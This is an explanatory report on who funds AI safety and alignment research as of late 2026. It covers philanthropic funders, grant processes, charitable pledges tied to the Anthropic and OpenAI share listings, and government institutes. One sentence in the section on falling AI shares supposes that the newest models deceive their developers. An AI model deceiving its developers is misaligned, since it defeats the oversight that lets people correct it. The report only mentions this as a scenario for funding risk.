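Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects figures for the other donors. Manifund is a website where donors fund projects in public. The table uses the bulletin's figures as of 1 November 2026, except for Coefficient Giving's own totals.

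| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Commitments, on track in September |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target Longview has since taken down |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Recommendations from its main round |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | Up to $100 million | A plan that includes other causes |
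| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | Private communications cited by Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | $7 million given by 1 November |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $1.2 million | $4 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Astralis Foundation | No annual figure | $100 million | A plan, with over $60 million raised by August |
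| Lightcone Commons | Not yet open | $45 million | Expected from its first round |

Longview mainly advises rich donors on where to give. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also funds animal welfare. Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Wendy Schmidt. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. It had given $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, but its public database lists only $1.2 million for 2025. Most of its remaining $3.7 million went to existing applicants, and about $0.9 million helped start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

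The 2025 column adds up to about $508 million, of which Coefficient Giving supplied 69%. The sum leaves out Astralis, $7 million from the Future of Life Institute, many small donors, and all spending by governments and AI companies. It also counts some money twice, because the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. These errors probably don't change Coefficient Giving's share of donations much. If the table missed another $50 million of donations, that share would still be about 63%.

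Its share of the 2026 column is also about 63%, but that assumes the other funders meet some ambitious targets. Adding the $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation would lower the share to about 55%.

### Why the totals for Coefficient Giving differ

Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $409 million, $58 million more than Coefficient Giving does. Manifund added $324.3 million in published grants from a fund for advanced AI to $85.0 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. Some of the second fund's grants probably had little to do with AI. The first fund may also have made AI policy grants, which Coefficient Giving doesn't mention when describing its own total.

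The published lists are incomplete. In November 2026, for example, they still didn't include the $160 million grant to Resolution. Coefficient Giving's $351 million is more than the total of its AI fund's published grants, so some of it must have come from unpublished grants or from other funds. The lists also change as staff move or re-date grants, and the second fund's total for 2025 fell by $12 million in two weeks. The $351 million is probably the better figure for AI safety, but using $409 million would only raise Coefficient Giving's share to 72%.

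### Investigated grants and requests for proposals

Coefficient Giving usually looks for groups to fund instead of waiting for applications. A grantmaker identifies a promising group, or persuades someone to start one, and asks for a plan and a budget. The grantmaker then questions the team, talks to people who know its work, and may suggest a larger budget or make part of the money depend on progress. Finally, the grantmaker writes a recommendation for someone else to approve.

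In principle, Coefficient Giving divides money between causes so that the last dollar does about as much good in each, and funds any proposal that does more good per dollar than that. This rule works well for comparing existing proposals but doesn't help much with organisations that don't exist yet. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes that many of its best grants were far better than the rule required, but only after staff had recruited a founder. An early grant can also look unimpressive. In 2019, Coefficient Giving made its first grant, of $250,000, to what became MATS, then a student side project. Its first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now trains around 100 at a time.

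In a request for proposals, the funder publishes a list of topics and invites anyone to apply. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a request for policy work, is a typical example. Astralis and Macroscopic offered around $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. The first application was meant to take under an hour, and applicants could expect a reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight.

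Requests for proposals let a small staff reach researchers it has never met. Coefficient Giving says one from early 2025 helped it more than triple its technical safety funding, which went to over 200 recipients or projects that year. But the funder has to read every application. One small programme, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications in 2026 and funded 33. Decisions can also be late. Schmidt Sciences closed two requests in May 2026 and planned to decide by the end of the summer, but by 1 November it hadn't announced any awards.

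### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several people to value each application and uses software to combine their answers. It calls this the S-process, for "simulation". Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor, developed it with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka.

Each "recommender" reads applications and estimates how valuable the first dollar to each applicant would be, and how much money the applicant could use before another dollar did no good. The recommenders discuss their estimates and revise them. The funder makes similar estimates about how much money to entrust to each recommender. Software then simulates giving the money away. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes recommenders taking turns, each giving from their share to whichever applications they value most at the time.

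In the simplest version, the value of the next dollar is v × (1 − x/m), where v is the value of the first dollar, x is the money the applicant already has in the simulation, and m is the most it could use. Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, take turns giving $100,000 to three applicants. Ana values the first dollar to a theory group at 10 and thinks the group could use $400,000. Her figures are 7 and $700,000 for a testing lab, and 2 and $200,000 for a training programme. Ben thinks the theory group is worthless. His figures are 8 and $400,000 for the lab, and 7 and $700,000 for the training programme.

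| Turn | Theory group | Testing lab | Training programme | Who gets $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 7 | 2 | Theory group |
| Ben | 0 | 8 | 7 | Testing lab |
| Ana | 7.5 | 6 | 2 | Theory group |
| Ben | 0 | 6 | 7 | Training programme |
| Ana | 5 | 6 | 1 | Testing lab |

The theory group gets $200,000 even though Ben wouldn't have given it anything. A committee that needed both recommenders to agree would have rejected it. The S-process is therefore good at funding unusual ideas, but one recommender's mistake can also be expensive.

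A grant can result from enthusiasm among a few people or milder support from many. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve recommenders in three groups, plus a simulated one that used the average of everyone's estimates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got $1.6 million, 97% of it from one group of three recommenders. FAR.AI got $919,000, 74% of it from the simulated average, which suggests its support was broader but less intense.

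Mowshowitz (2025), one of the recommenders, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he could not seriously investigate all the promising applications, even after working well beyond the required hours. The software can combine the recommenders' estimates consistently, but it can't make up for research they didn't have time to do.

The results aren't final, because Tallinn can adjust the amounts and the company that runs the process can refuse to arrange a grant it considers harmful. In 2026 the company consulted nine outside organisations about 30 to 35 disputed grants, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). One of them, FAR.AI, advised on grants to others while receiving money from the fund itself. The company first told recommenders that the panel could veto grants, then said this was a mistake and the advice wasn't binding. Some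 applications that recommenders had supported didn't get funding.

More than a quarter of the $34.3 million recommended in 2025 also depended on other people's donations, because the fund promised to match what a recipient raised elsewhere, up to a limit. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, enough to secure the full $1.6 million match. MIRI still fell well short of its $6 million target. Over 70% of the donations arrived on or after 25 December, but many people give at the end of the year anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the match helped.

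A full round takes months. Applications for the 2026 main round closed on 22 April, and the recommendations came out on 30 September. Applicants who can't wait may ask for a Speculation Grant, which about 40 people can approve from budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in July 2026, uses a simplified S-process and hopes to run a round every month. It charges 5% on top of each grant, including 2% for the evaluators.

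### Larger and faster grants in 2026

Most of the grants of over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made for catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its grant to Redwood Research is for more than $70 million over two years, or more than $35 million a year. A few days before Coefficient Giving gave that figure, Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the grant at $36 million, which might have been one year's share of the same money.

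Coefficient Giving is giving Epoch AI $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave over the previous four. That is at least 2.7 times as much per year, and Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity.

Decisions are also faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after their first conversation. By comparison, venture capitalists take 83 days on average to decide on a deal.

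Tsimerman's institute will soon need more money. It wants 30 to 100 mathematicians for September 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. If each cost $380,000 a year, the cost of a well-paid junior researcher with a compute allowance, 100 of them would cost $38 million a year. The $10 million lets the institute start, but would cover only about three months at that size.

Coefficient Giving says it is moving quickly for two main reasons. It thinks AI that transforms society could arrive within a few years, so research that starts late might be useless. It also expects other donors to bring much more money, and wants organisations to be large enough to use that money well when it arrives. Moving quickly means fewer people check each decision, and a mistake on a $70 million grant wastes much more money than a mistake on a $250,000 one. Coefficient Giving is still limited mainly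 by staff time.

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations. Founders can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea, up to $20 million to build an organisation, and from $20 million to more than $200 million to expand one that is doing well. Coefficient Giving also invests in companies, and by default donates its shares in them to a malaria charity so that it has no financial interest in the AI policies it supports.

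### What happens if a large donor disappears?

The field lost one of its largest donors, the FTX Future Fund, in November 2022. When the fund opened that February, it hoped to give at least $100 million within the year and said it could give up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million across all its causes, including AI safety. Its team resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its commitments.

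Some grantees had hired people or made plans expecting money that never came. Others had received their grants but couldn't safely spend them, because US law sometimes lets creditors recover gifts a company made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research, decided to return its $1.25 million grant because it thought the money belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruist organisations, later agreed to repay about $26.8 million.

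Open Philanthropy invited FTX grantees left without funding to apply to it, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered Speculation Grants as a quick alternative. But Open Philanthropy now had to cover more of the field without any additional money. It paused most new commitments in this area and then raised its standards, so even groups that had never taken FTX money found it harder to get funding.

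Coefficient Giving is unlikely to collapse in the same way, because its main donors' fortune doesn't depend on a company that holds customers' deposits. Its money also comes from more people than it used to. Donors other than Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025. But if it had halved its AI safety giving that year, the other funders in the table would have had to more than double theirs to fill the gap.

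The other funders aren't fully independent of it either. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026 and is providing $29 million of the $63 million in its main round. Both men also help fund Lightcone Commons. A researcher who applies to three of the funders in the table could therefore be asking the same donor for money each time.

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn both have a lot of their wealth in AI, so a crash in AI companies' share prices could hurt both at once. One commenter on Chen's questions thought this might not matter much, because funding would be worth less in that world. That is plausible if the crash happened because AI had stopped improving, but less reassuring if investors lost money while AI kept getting more capable, perhaps because competition had driven down prices.

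FAR.AI has tried to avoid relying on one donor. It secured more than $30 million in 2025 and names five main supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* argues that having several funders protects the organization's independence and lets it plan beyond a single grant.

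But these funders overlap. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, began in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. The AI Safety Fund's backers included Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn and four AI companies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

FAR.AI doesn't say how much each funder gave, but the amounts are probably very unequal too. In September 2025 it received one grant of $28.7 million over three years. Schmidt Sciences gave about $10 million to all its AI safety grantees that year, the AI Safety Fund had just over $10 million in its whole existence, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's share was under $1 million, most of it conditional on matching donations. The large grant therefore almost certainly came from Coefficient Giving, and could account for up to 96% of the total. The smaller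 funders can help FAR.AI through a short gap or support a project that Coefficient Giving rejects. But if Coefficient Giving didn't renew the grant in 2028, FAR.AI would have to find almost $10 million a year elsewhere.

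## Will the new AI fortunes pay for alignment research?

The owners of Anthropic and OpenAI shares could pay for far more alignment research than donors fund today. At November 2026 prices, they have promised or hold about $570 billion for charity. Spending 0.1% of that in a year would exceed everything donors committed to AI safety in 2025. But the owners can't easily sell most of the shares yet, and the biggest gifts they have announced are for jobs, health and training.

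### What Anthropic's founders, staff and board have promised

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. That figure includes shares it has yet to issue, such as those it owes to staff. Its market value, which excludes those shares, is much lower. *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the market value briefly dipped to $999.5 billion five days after the listing.

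Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which the Utah broadcaster KSL values at $112 billion at the listing price, or an average of $16 billion each. The pledges are voluntary and the founders can withdraw them, as Dagens PS's Swedish article *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out. The founders can already sell some of their shares, and Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million worth the day after trading began, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Those two sales raised more than all donors combined committed to AI safety in 2025, but the Amodeis can spend the money however they like.

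Anthropic's staff have also pledged shares, which the company matches three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. About half of its employees take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. Assuming a price of about $95 a share, TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion and that the match could add $53 billion. At the listing price, those figures would be about $20 billion and $46 billion.

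The match lets staff direct more money to charity than they give themselves. A longer-serving employee who gives $1 million in shares directs $4 million to charity. However, many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 because of a lock-up, an agreement that stops insiders from selling everything as soon as a company lists. Some may change their minds about giving before then.

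Anthropic itself has promised 5% of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. That is nearly 850 million shares, worth about $71 billion at the listing price. The fund could get another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by half, which would first happen at $124.50 a share. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the board will decide whether to make these additions, and that the fund won't use its shares for lobbying or political gifts.

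Anthropic wholly owns the fund, a limited liability company, so it keeps control of the shares until the fund gives them or the proceeds away. Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, report that the plan needed shareholders' approval and that Anthropic would publish details of the fund's governance later. Unless those rules require an independent board or a minimum rate of giving, Anthropic could leave most of the shares in the fund for decades.

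### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation holds about 26% of OpenAI. Investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion in November 2026 (Interfax-Ukraine, *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*). At that valuation, the foundation's stake would be worth about $325 billion, though it may be worth somewhat less if OpenAI's recent share sales have reduced the foundation's percentage. The foundation's own accounts put its OpenAI equity and share rights at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, before OpenAI's value more than doubled (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

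The OpenAI Foundation's grants have been tiny by comparison. It gave about $41 million in 2025, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese report on its tax filing. In March 2026 its chair, Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, including the first part of its $25 billion pledge, which has no end date, for curing diseases and AI resilience. In the eight months to December 2026 it approved $1 billion of grants and paid out several hundred million dollars.

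Model safety is one of four areas in the foundation's resilience programme, along with biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. In June, Zaremba said in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants across the programme, but gave no figure for model safety. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million. Alignment would get only part of that, because the foundation also counts independent testing and industry standards as model safety. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, which would require much larger grants since June or a much broader definition of safety.

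Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the programme, writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. Zaremba still considers alignment critical but now sees it as only one part of the problem, and told Heath (2026) more bluntly, in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, that "There is no way to align fire." The remark is a fair guide to how the programme will divide its money, although fire is a poor comparison because it doesn't pursue goals.

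The table compares the five sources of money, using Anthropic's listing price and OpenAI's November valuation.

| Source | Value | Who chooses the recipients | How binding it is | When it can sell shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders | $112 billion | Each founder | Voluntary and revocable | Some already, the rest in stages |
| Anthropic staff | About $20 billion | Each employee | Depends on staff keeping their pledges | Mostly from spring 2027 |
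| Anthropic's match | About $46 billion | The employee who gives | Anthropic has reserved the shares but owes them only when staff give | After the staff gift |
| Public Benefit Fund | About $71 billion | Anthropic | Depends on rules still to come | No date announced |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $325 billion | The foundation's board | It already owns the shares and must use them for its charitable mission | Large sales probably after OpenAI lists, expected in 2027 |

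The foundation's money is the most secure in one sense, because it is already charitable and doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise. But the foundation's board is essentially the same as the company's, which worries some of the critics quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The foundation is also legally a public charity, so it doesn't have to pay out 5% of its assets a year as private foundations do.

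### Ransohoff's estimate, step by step

In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in *The third wave of American philanthropy* that the new AI fortunes would soon add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to charitable giving. Ransohoff called the estimate napkin maths.

- **OpenAI Foundation:** 26% of a company worth $850 billion is about $220 billion.
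- **Anthropic's founders:** Ransohoff assumed that they owned 13% of a company worth $900 billion and would give away 80% of it, or about $90 billion.
- **Anthropic's staff:** An earlier estimate put $20 billion to $40 billion in their charitable accounts when Anthropic was worth $350 billion. Scaling that up to $900 billion would give $51 billion to $103 billion, and Ransohoff used $60 billion.
- **Rate of giving:** The three sums add up to $370 billion. If the donors spent 10% a year, they would give $37 billion.

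For the high figure, Ransohoff assumed that both companies would double in value and that worried donors would give 15% a year. That comes to $111 billion, which Ransohoff rounded down to about $100 billion.

The first three assumptions have held up fairly well. Anthropic's founders own about 9% of the company, less than Ransohoff assumed, but its value rose by two thirds. The estimate also predates the Public Benefit Fund. With November's figures, the total is about $570 billion, and 10% of that is $57 billion a year.

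The 10% rate is much more doubtful. Ransohoff chose it because foundations pay out 5% to 9% of their assets a year on average, and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gives money or shares, takes the tax deduction immediately, and recommends grants later.

Average payout rates may be a poor guide to how much a few enormous donors will give. Arcot (2026) cites research showing that 17 of the 40 largest US foundations paid out less than 5% a year over five years, although the average for all foundations is close to 7%. Fortune (2026) reports that donor-advised funds hold over $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of it a year, but some donors empty their accounts quickly while others barely touch them. The Stanford political theorist Rob Reich made this point in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July discussion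 with Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger. Reich added that the organisations running these accounts charge fees on the money they hold, so they gain when donors wait.

Other sceptics point to how little rich people usually give. Nick Allardice, who runs the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, says the very rich give about 1.2% of their assets a year, according to Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026). At that rate, the $570 billion would yield about $7 billion a year in donations. Geneva Global also quotes the journalist Michael Kavate, who could think of only two major billionaires who had consistently given away 10% or more of their fortunes each year, MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney.

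The 1.2% rate isn't quite comparable to Ransohoff's 10%, because it covers everything rich people own, including money they never meant to give away, while the 10% applies only to money that a charity already holds or that someone has promised. A founder who gave 1.2% of an unchanging fortune each year would need 67 years to give away 80% of it. The founders may also be in more of a hurry than most donors. Reich thinks Ransohoff's estimate could be far too low if they really believe that AI will transform the world within a decade or two, since a gift made after that might achieve much less.

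The OpenAI Foundation's giving is the best evidence so far, because the foundation already owns its shares and has a staff. At Ransohoff's rate, it would give $22 billion a year. It approved $1 billion in eight months, a rate of $1.5 billion a year, which is less than 0.5% of its stake. It may speed up once it can sell shares more easily. Berger suspects it will eventually become a private foundation and have to pay out 5% a year, which would be about $16 billion at November's valuation.

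Berger thinks 10% is "not a crazy assumption" for these donors overall, but stresses that the early years are especially uncertain. Most Anthropic staff can't sell shares until spring, so new giving in 2027 will probably be closer to Allardice's $7 billion than to Ransohoff's $37 billion.

### How much of it would go to alignment?

Alignment research needs only a small share of these sums. The table shows how much the field would receive each year at three levels of total giving.

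| Total new giving | 0.5% to alignment | 2% to alignment | 10% to alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 billion | $35 million | $140 million | $700 million |
| $37 billion | $185 million | $740 million | $3.7 billion |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $2 billion | $10 billion |

Coefficient Giving committed $157 million to technical safety research in 2025. Adding 0.5% of the $37 billion, or $185 million, would slightly more than double that. At $500,000 per person per year, the $185 million would pay for 370 people. A 2% share would pay for about 1,500 people, and a 10% share for 7,400.

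The gifts announced so far are mostly for causes other than alignment research. The OpenAI Foundation has announced $250 million for research on jobs and the economy and $100 million for health, mainly Alzheimer's disease. Another $50 million is for 163 local nonprofits, according to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). Anthropic is giving $200 million to study and ease AI's effects on workers. It is also spending $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits that want to use AI, according to 2 News' *Philanthropy Anthropic*, and has given $50 million to the city of San Francisco.

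Together with the $130 million for resilience, these gifts total $930 million. Model safety would get 14% of that even if it received all the resilience money, and 3.5% if the programme's four areas split the money equally. The total leaves out the foundation's other approved grants, which go well beyond the ones named here, and Anthropic's own research, which the company pays for as a business expense.

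Neither institution has much reason to put alignment first. Both companies face public anger about lost jobs, and a gift to displaced workers or sick people is easier to explain than one for research into what a model might do in future. Anthropic named the labour market as a focus of its new fund and said "bolder approaches may be needed" there. Given these priorities, a 2% share for alignment seems plausible, while 10% would require the institutions to change them clearly.

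Anthropic's staff are a more promising source of funding. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of their money would go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism. If 10% of the $66 billion from staff and the company's match were paid out each year, and a tenth of that went to alignment, researchers would get $660 million a year. The OpenAI Foundation would have to spend about two thirds of its planned $1 billion on alignment to equal that.

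But effective altruists also care about global health and animal welfare, and charities in both fields are already preparing for the money. It is also unclear how many Anthropic employees share the movement's priorities. Dagens PS cites a Financial Times count of just over 60 current and former staff who have promised at least 10% of their income to charity through Giving What We Can, an organisation with close ties to the movement. The company has 5,300 employees. Some donors will have quite different interests. At least one founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a US government savings programme for children, according to KSL.

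Berger expects donors to give well under half of the new money on the advice of organisations like Coefficient Giving, partly because the OpenAI Foundation controls so much of it and will make its own decisions. That could be good for the field, which now depends heavily on Coefficient Giving. A researcher whom Coefficient Giving turned down might get funding from an Anthropic engineer who liked the idea.

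### If AI shares fall

All five sources depend on the share prices of two AI companies. Each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the Public Benefit Fund's value by about $850 million.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day. Five days later they closed at $81.91, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). That fall cut the value of the founders' pledge by about $40 billion, more than Ransohoff's low estimate for a full year of giving from every source. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reports that the reason for the last day's fall wasn't immediately clear. Many shares drop soon after a listing, so a bad first week is weak evidence about the long run.

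OpenAI is in a weaker position. The Ukrainian site Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI postponed its listing and had hoped to raise $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It settled for less when AI shares slumped. The lower valuation alone made the foundation's stake worth about $39 billion less than OpenAI had hoped. OpenAI also expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), so it will keep needing new investors.

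A deliberate slowdown of AI development could also cause a crash. If researchers found that the newest models were deceiving their developers, and governments halted the training of more powerful ones, investors would expect lower sales and share prices would probably fall. Donors would then have less to give just when researchers had gained time to solve the problem. If AI instead improved very quickly, donors would have plenty to give, but researchers would have little time to use the money.

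A moderate fall in the companies' value wouldn't leave the field poor. If both companies lost half their value and donors still gave 10% a year, 2% of those donations would provide about $570 million for alignment. After a 90% fall, the same share would provide about $115 million, less than Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety in 2025. Coefficient Giving might not be able to make up the difference, because its main donors were early investors in Anthropic. KSL reports that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025, so they no longer profit from it personally, but the stake's value still depends on Anthropic.

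Donors can reduce this risk by selling early. An employee who puts shares into a donor-advised fund in spring 2027 could have the fund sell them immediately and hold cash or a broad mix of investments. The account would grow less if Anthropic did well, but a research group could rely on a three-year grant from it. This is harder for the OpenAI Foundation because it can't sell its $325 billion stake quickly without pushing down the price, and every share it sells reduces its ownership of the company it is supposed to oversee.

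## What do governments pay for?

Governments spend very roughly $140 million a year on AI safety through dedicated institutes and grant programmes, and more than half of it goes to one British institute. One donor, Coefficient Giving, committed about seven times the government total in 2026. But governments can do things that no donor can, such as requiring companies by law to open their models to testers, though so far they have mostly relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

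Governments support alignment research by paying their own researchers, giving grants to researchers elsewhere, or providing resources such as supercomputer time. Published totals often combine all three, so they are a poor guide for a university group, which can apply for grants but gets nothing directly from spending on government researchers' salaries.

### The British and American institutes

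The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release, does its own research and advises ministers. DSIT (2025), the science department that then ran it, planned to give AISI £66 million in the year to March 2026 and £60 million (about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound) in each of the next four years. That was a 9% cut in cash terms, and more after inflation. The £240 million in Civil Service World's *Spending Review* is the total for those four years, not a yearly budget.

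The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, compares AISI's £360 million in funding with the $10 million its American counterpart, CAISI, would get that year. The £360 million covers several years, so the almost 50-fold difference between the two figures overstates the gap. AISI's yearly budget is about eight times CAISI's, or almost six times according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

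AISI had roughly 100 employees in May. If they all earned £145,000, the top of the range it advertised in 2025, their salaries would come to less than a quarter of its budget. Much of the rest probably goes to compute, contractors and grants.

In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but didn't say over how many years. Spread evenly over the three financial years to March 2030, the money would raise AISI's yearly budget to £100 million. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists more than £415 million for "AI security" in the same government Budget. AISI's £120 million is about 29% of that, and the rest is for biosecurity and cyber defence.

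The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The deal in Congress sets a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement but a maximum of $10 million for CAISI, according to the wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ. Some of NIST's other AI work may also count as safety research. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for full funding next year, mentions interpretability and testing.

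A bill in the House would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million, but withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what it would need.

Alignment research probably wouldn't get much of the increase. NIST (2026) lists CAISI's focus areas as domestic AI adoption, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

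### Grants to outside researchers

ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research, runs the largest of these grant programmes, Safeguarded AI. The programme is worth about £59 million over several years and aims to put a mathematically checked "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI and the world. Researchers would write a model of the setting in which the AI acts and a specification of what counts as safe there. The gatekeeper would allow an action only if it came with a proof that the action met the specification. Modelling the setting is probably the hardest part, because a proof based on a wrong model guarantees nothing about the real world.

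The US National Science Foundation put about $7.5 million a year of its own money into its 2023 and 2024 programme on safe AI systems. That is less than 0.1% of the $8.8 billion Congress agreed to give it for fiscal 2026, after rejecting a proposed 57% cut (FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*). DARPA, the US military's research agency, put about $10 million into GARD, a programme that studied how to stop people from deceiving AI systems with doctored inputs. Alignment researchers mostly worry about deception by the AI systems themselves.

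Canada promised its AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years, some of it for outside researchers. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, has put about $9.8 million into evaluations. The UK's AISI runs a £5 million Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000 for work on misuse and on protecting critical systems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

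### The Alignment Project

On 30 July 2025, AISI announced a global fund of over £15 million specifically for alignment (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). Its partners included other governments, companies, venture capitalists and philanthropists, among them Canada's AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences.

Projects typically receive £50,000 to £1 million and can also get compute and expert support. At the earlier figure of $500,000 per person per year, £1 million would pay for two or three people for a year, though it could last longer at a university.

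The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, reviewed them with the alignment team and found about 100 very promising. The fund was £13 million to £17 million short of supporting those 100. If all of the first £15 million was available for them, they would have cost about £300,000 each on average.

OpenAI then committed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which helped bring the total to more than £27 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company had no say in choosing projects and its money went to proposals that reviewers had already vetted. Resolution, whose founders include the people who ran the fund, puts the fund's size at £30 million. The fund roughly doubled and closed most of the gap, but about a fifth of it came from OpenAI, so not all of it is government money.

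The projects cover subjects such as complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. Complexity theorists study how hard it is to solve a problem or check an answer. They might work out when a weak judge can reliably check a much stronger AI, a problem Beth Barnes ran into with human debaters. OpenAI pays outsiders to do this work because nobody knows which alignment methods will last, and because some useful ideas don't fit any company's plans.

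### Compute and credits

Britain launched Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol, in July 2025 (DSIT). It also plans to offer researchers twenty times as much computing capacity. The United States has a similar scheme, the National AI Research Resource, but a bill to put it into law had stalled in committee by early 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Researchers in every field compete for these machines, so counting their full cost as safety funding would be misleading.

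Companies also make gifts in kind to governments. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million of model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, twice what the government is giving it in cash. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value. If each £1 of credit costs 15p to supply, in line with Anthropic's cost of serving customers in early 2026, the full £200 million would cost about £30 million.

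### What only governments can do

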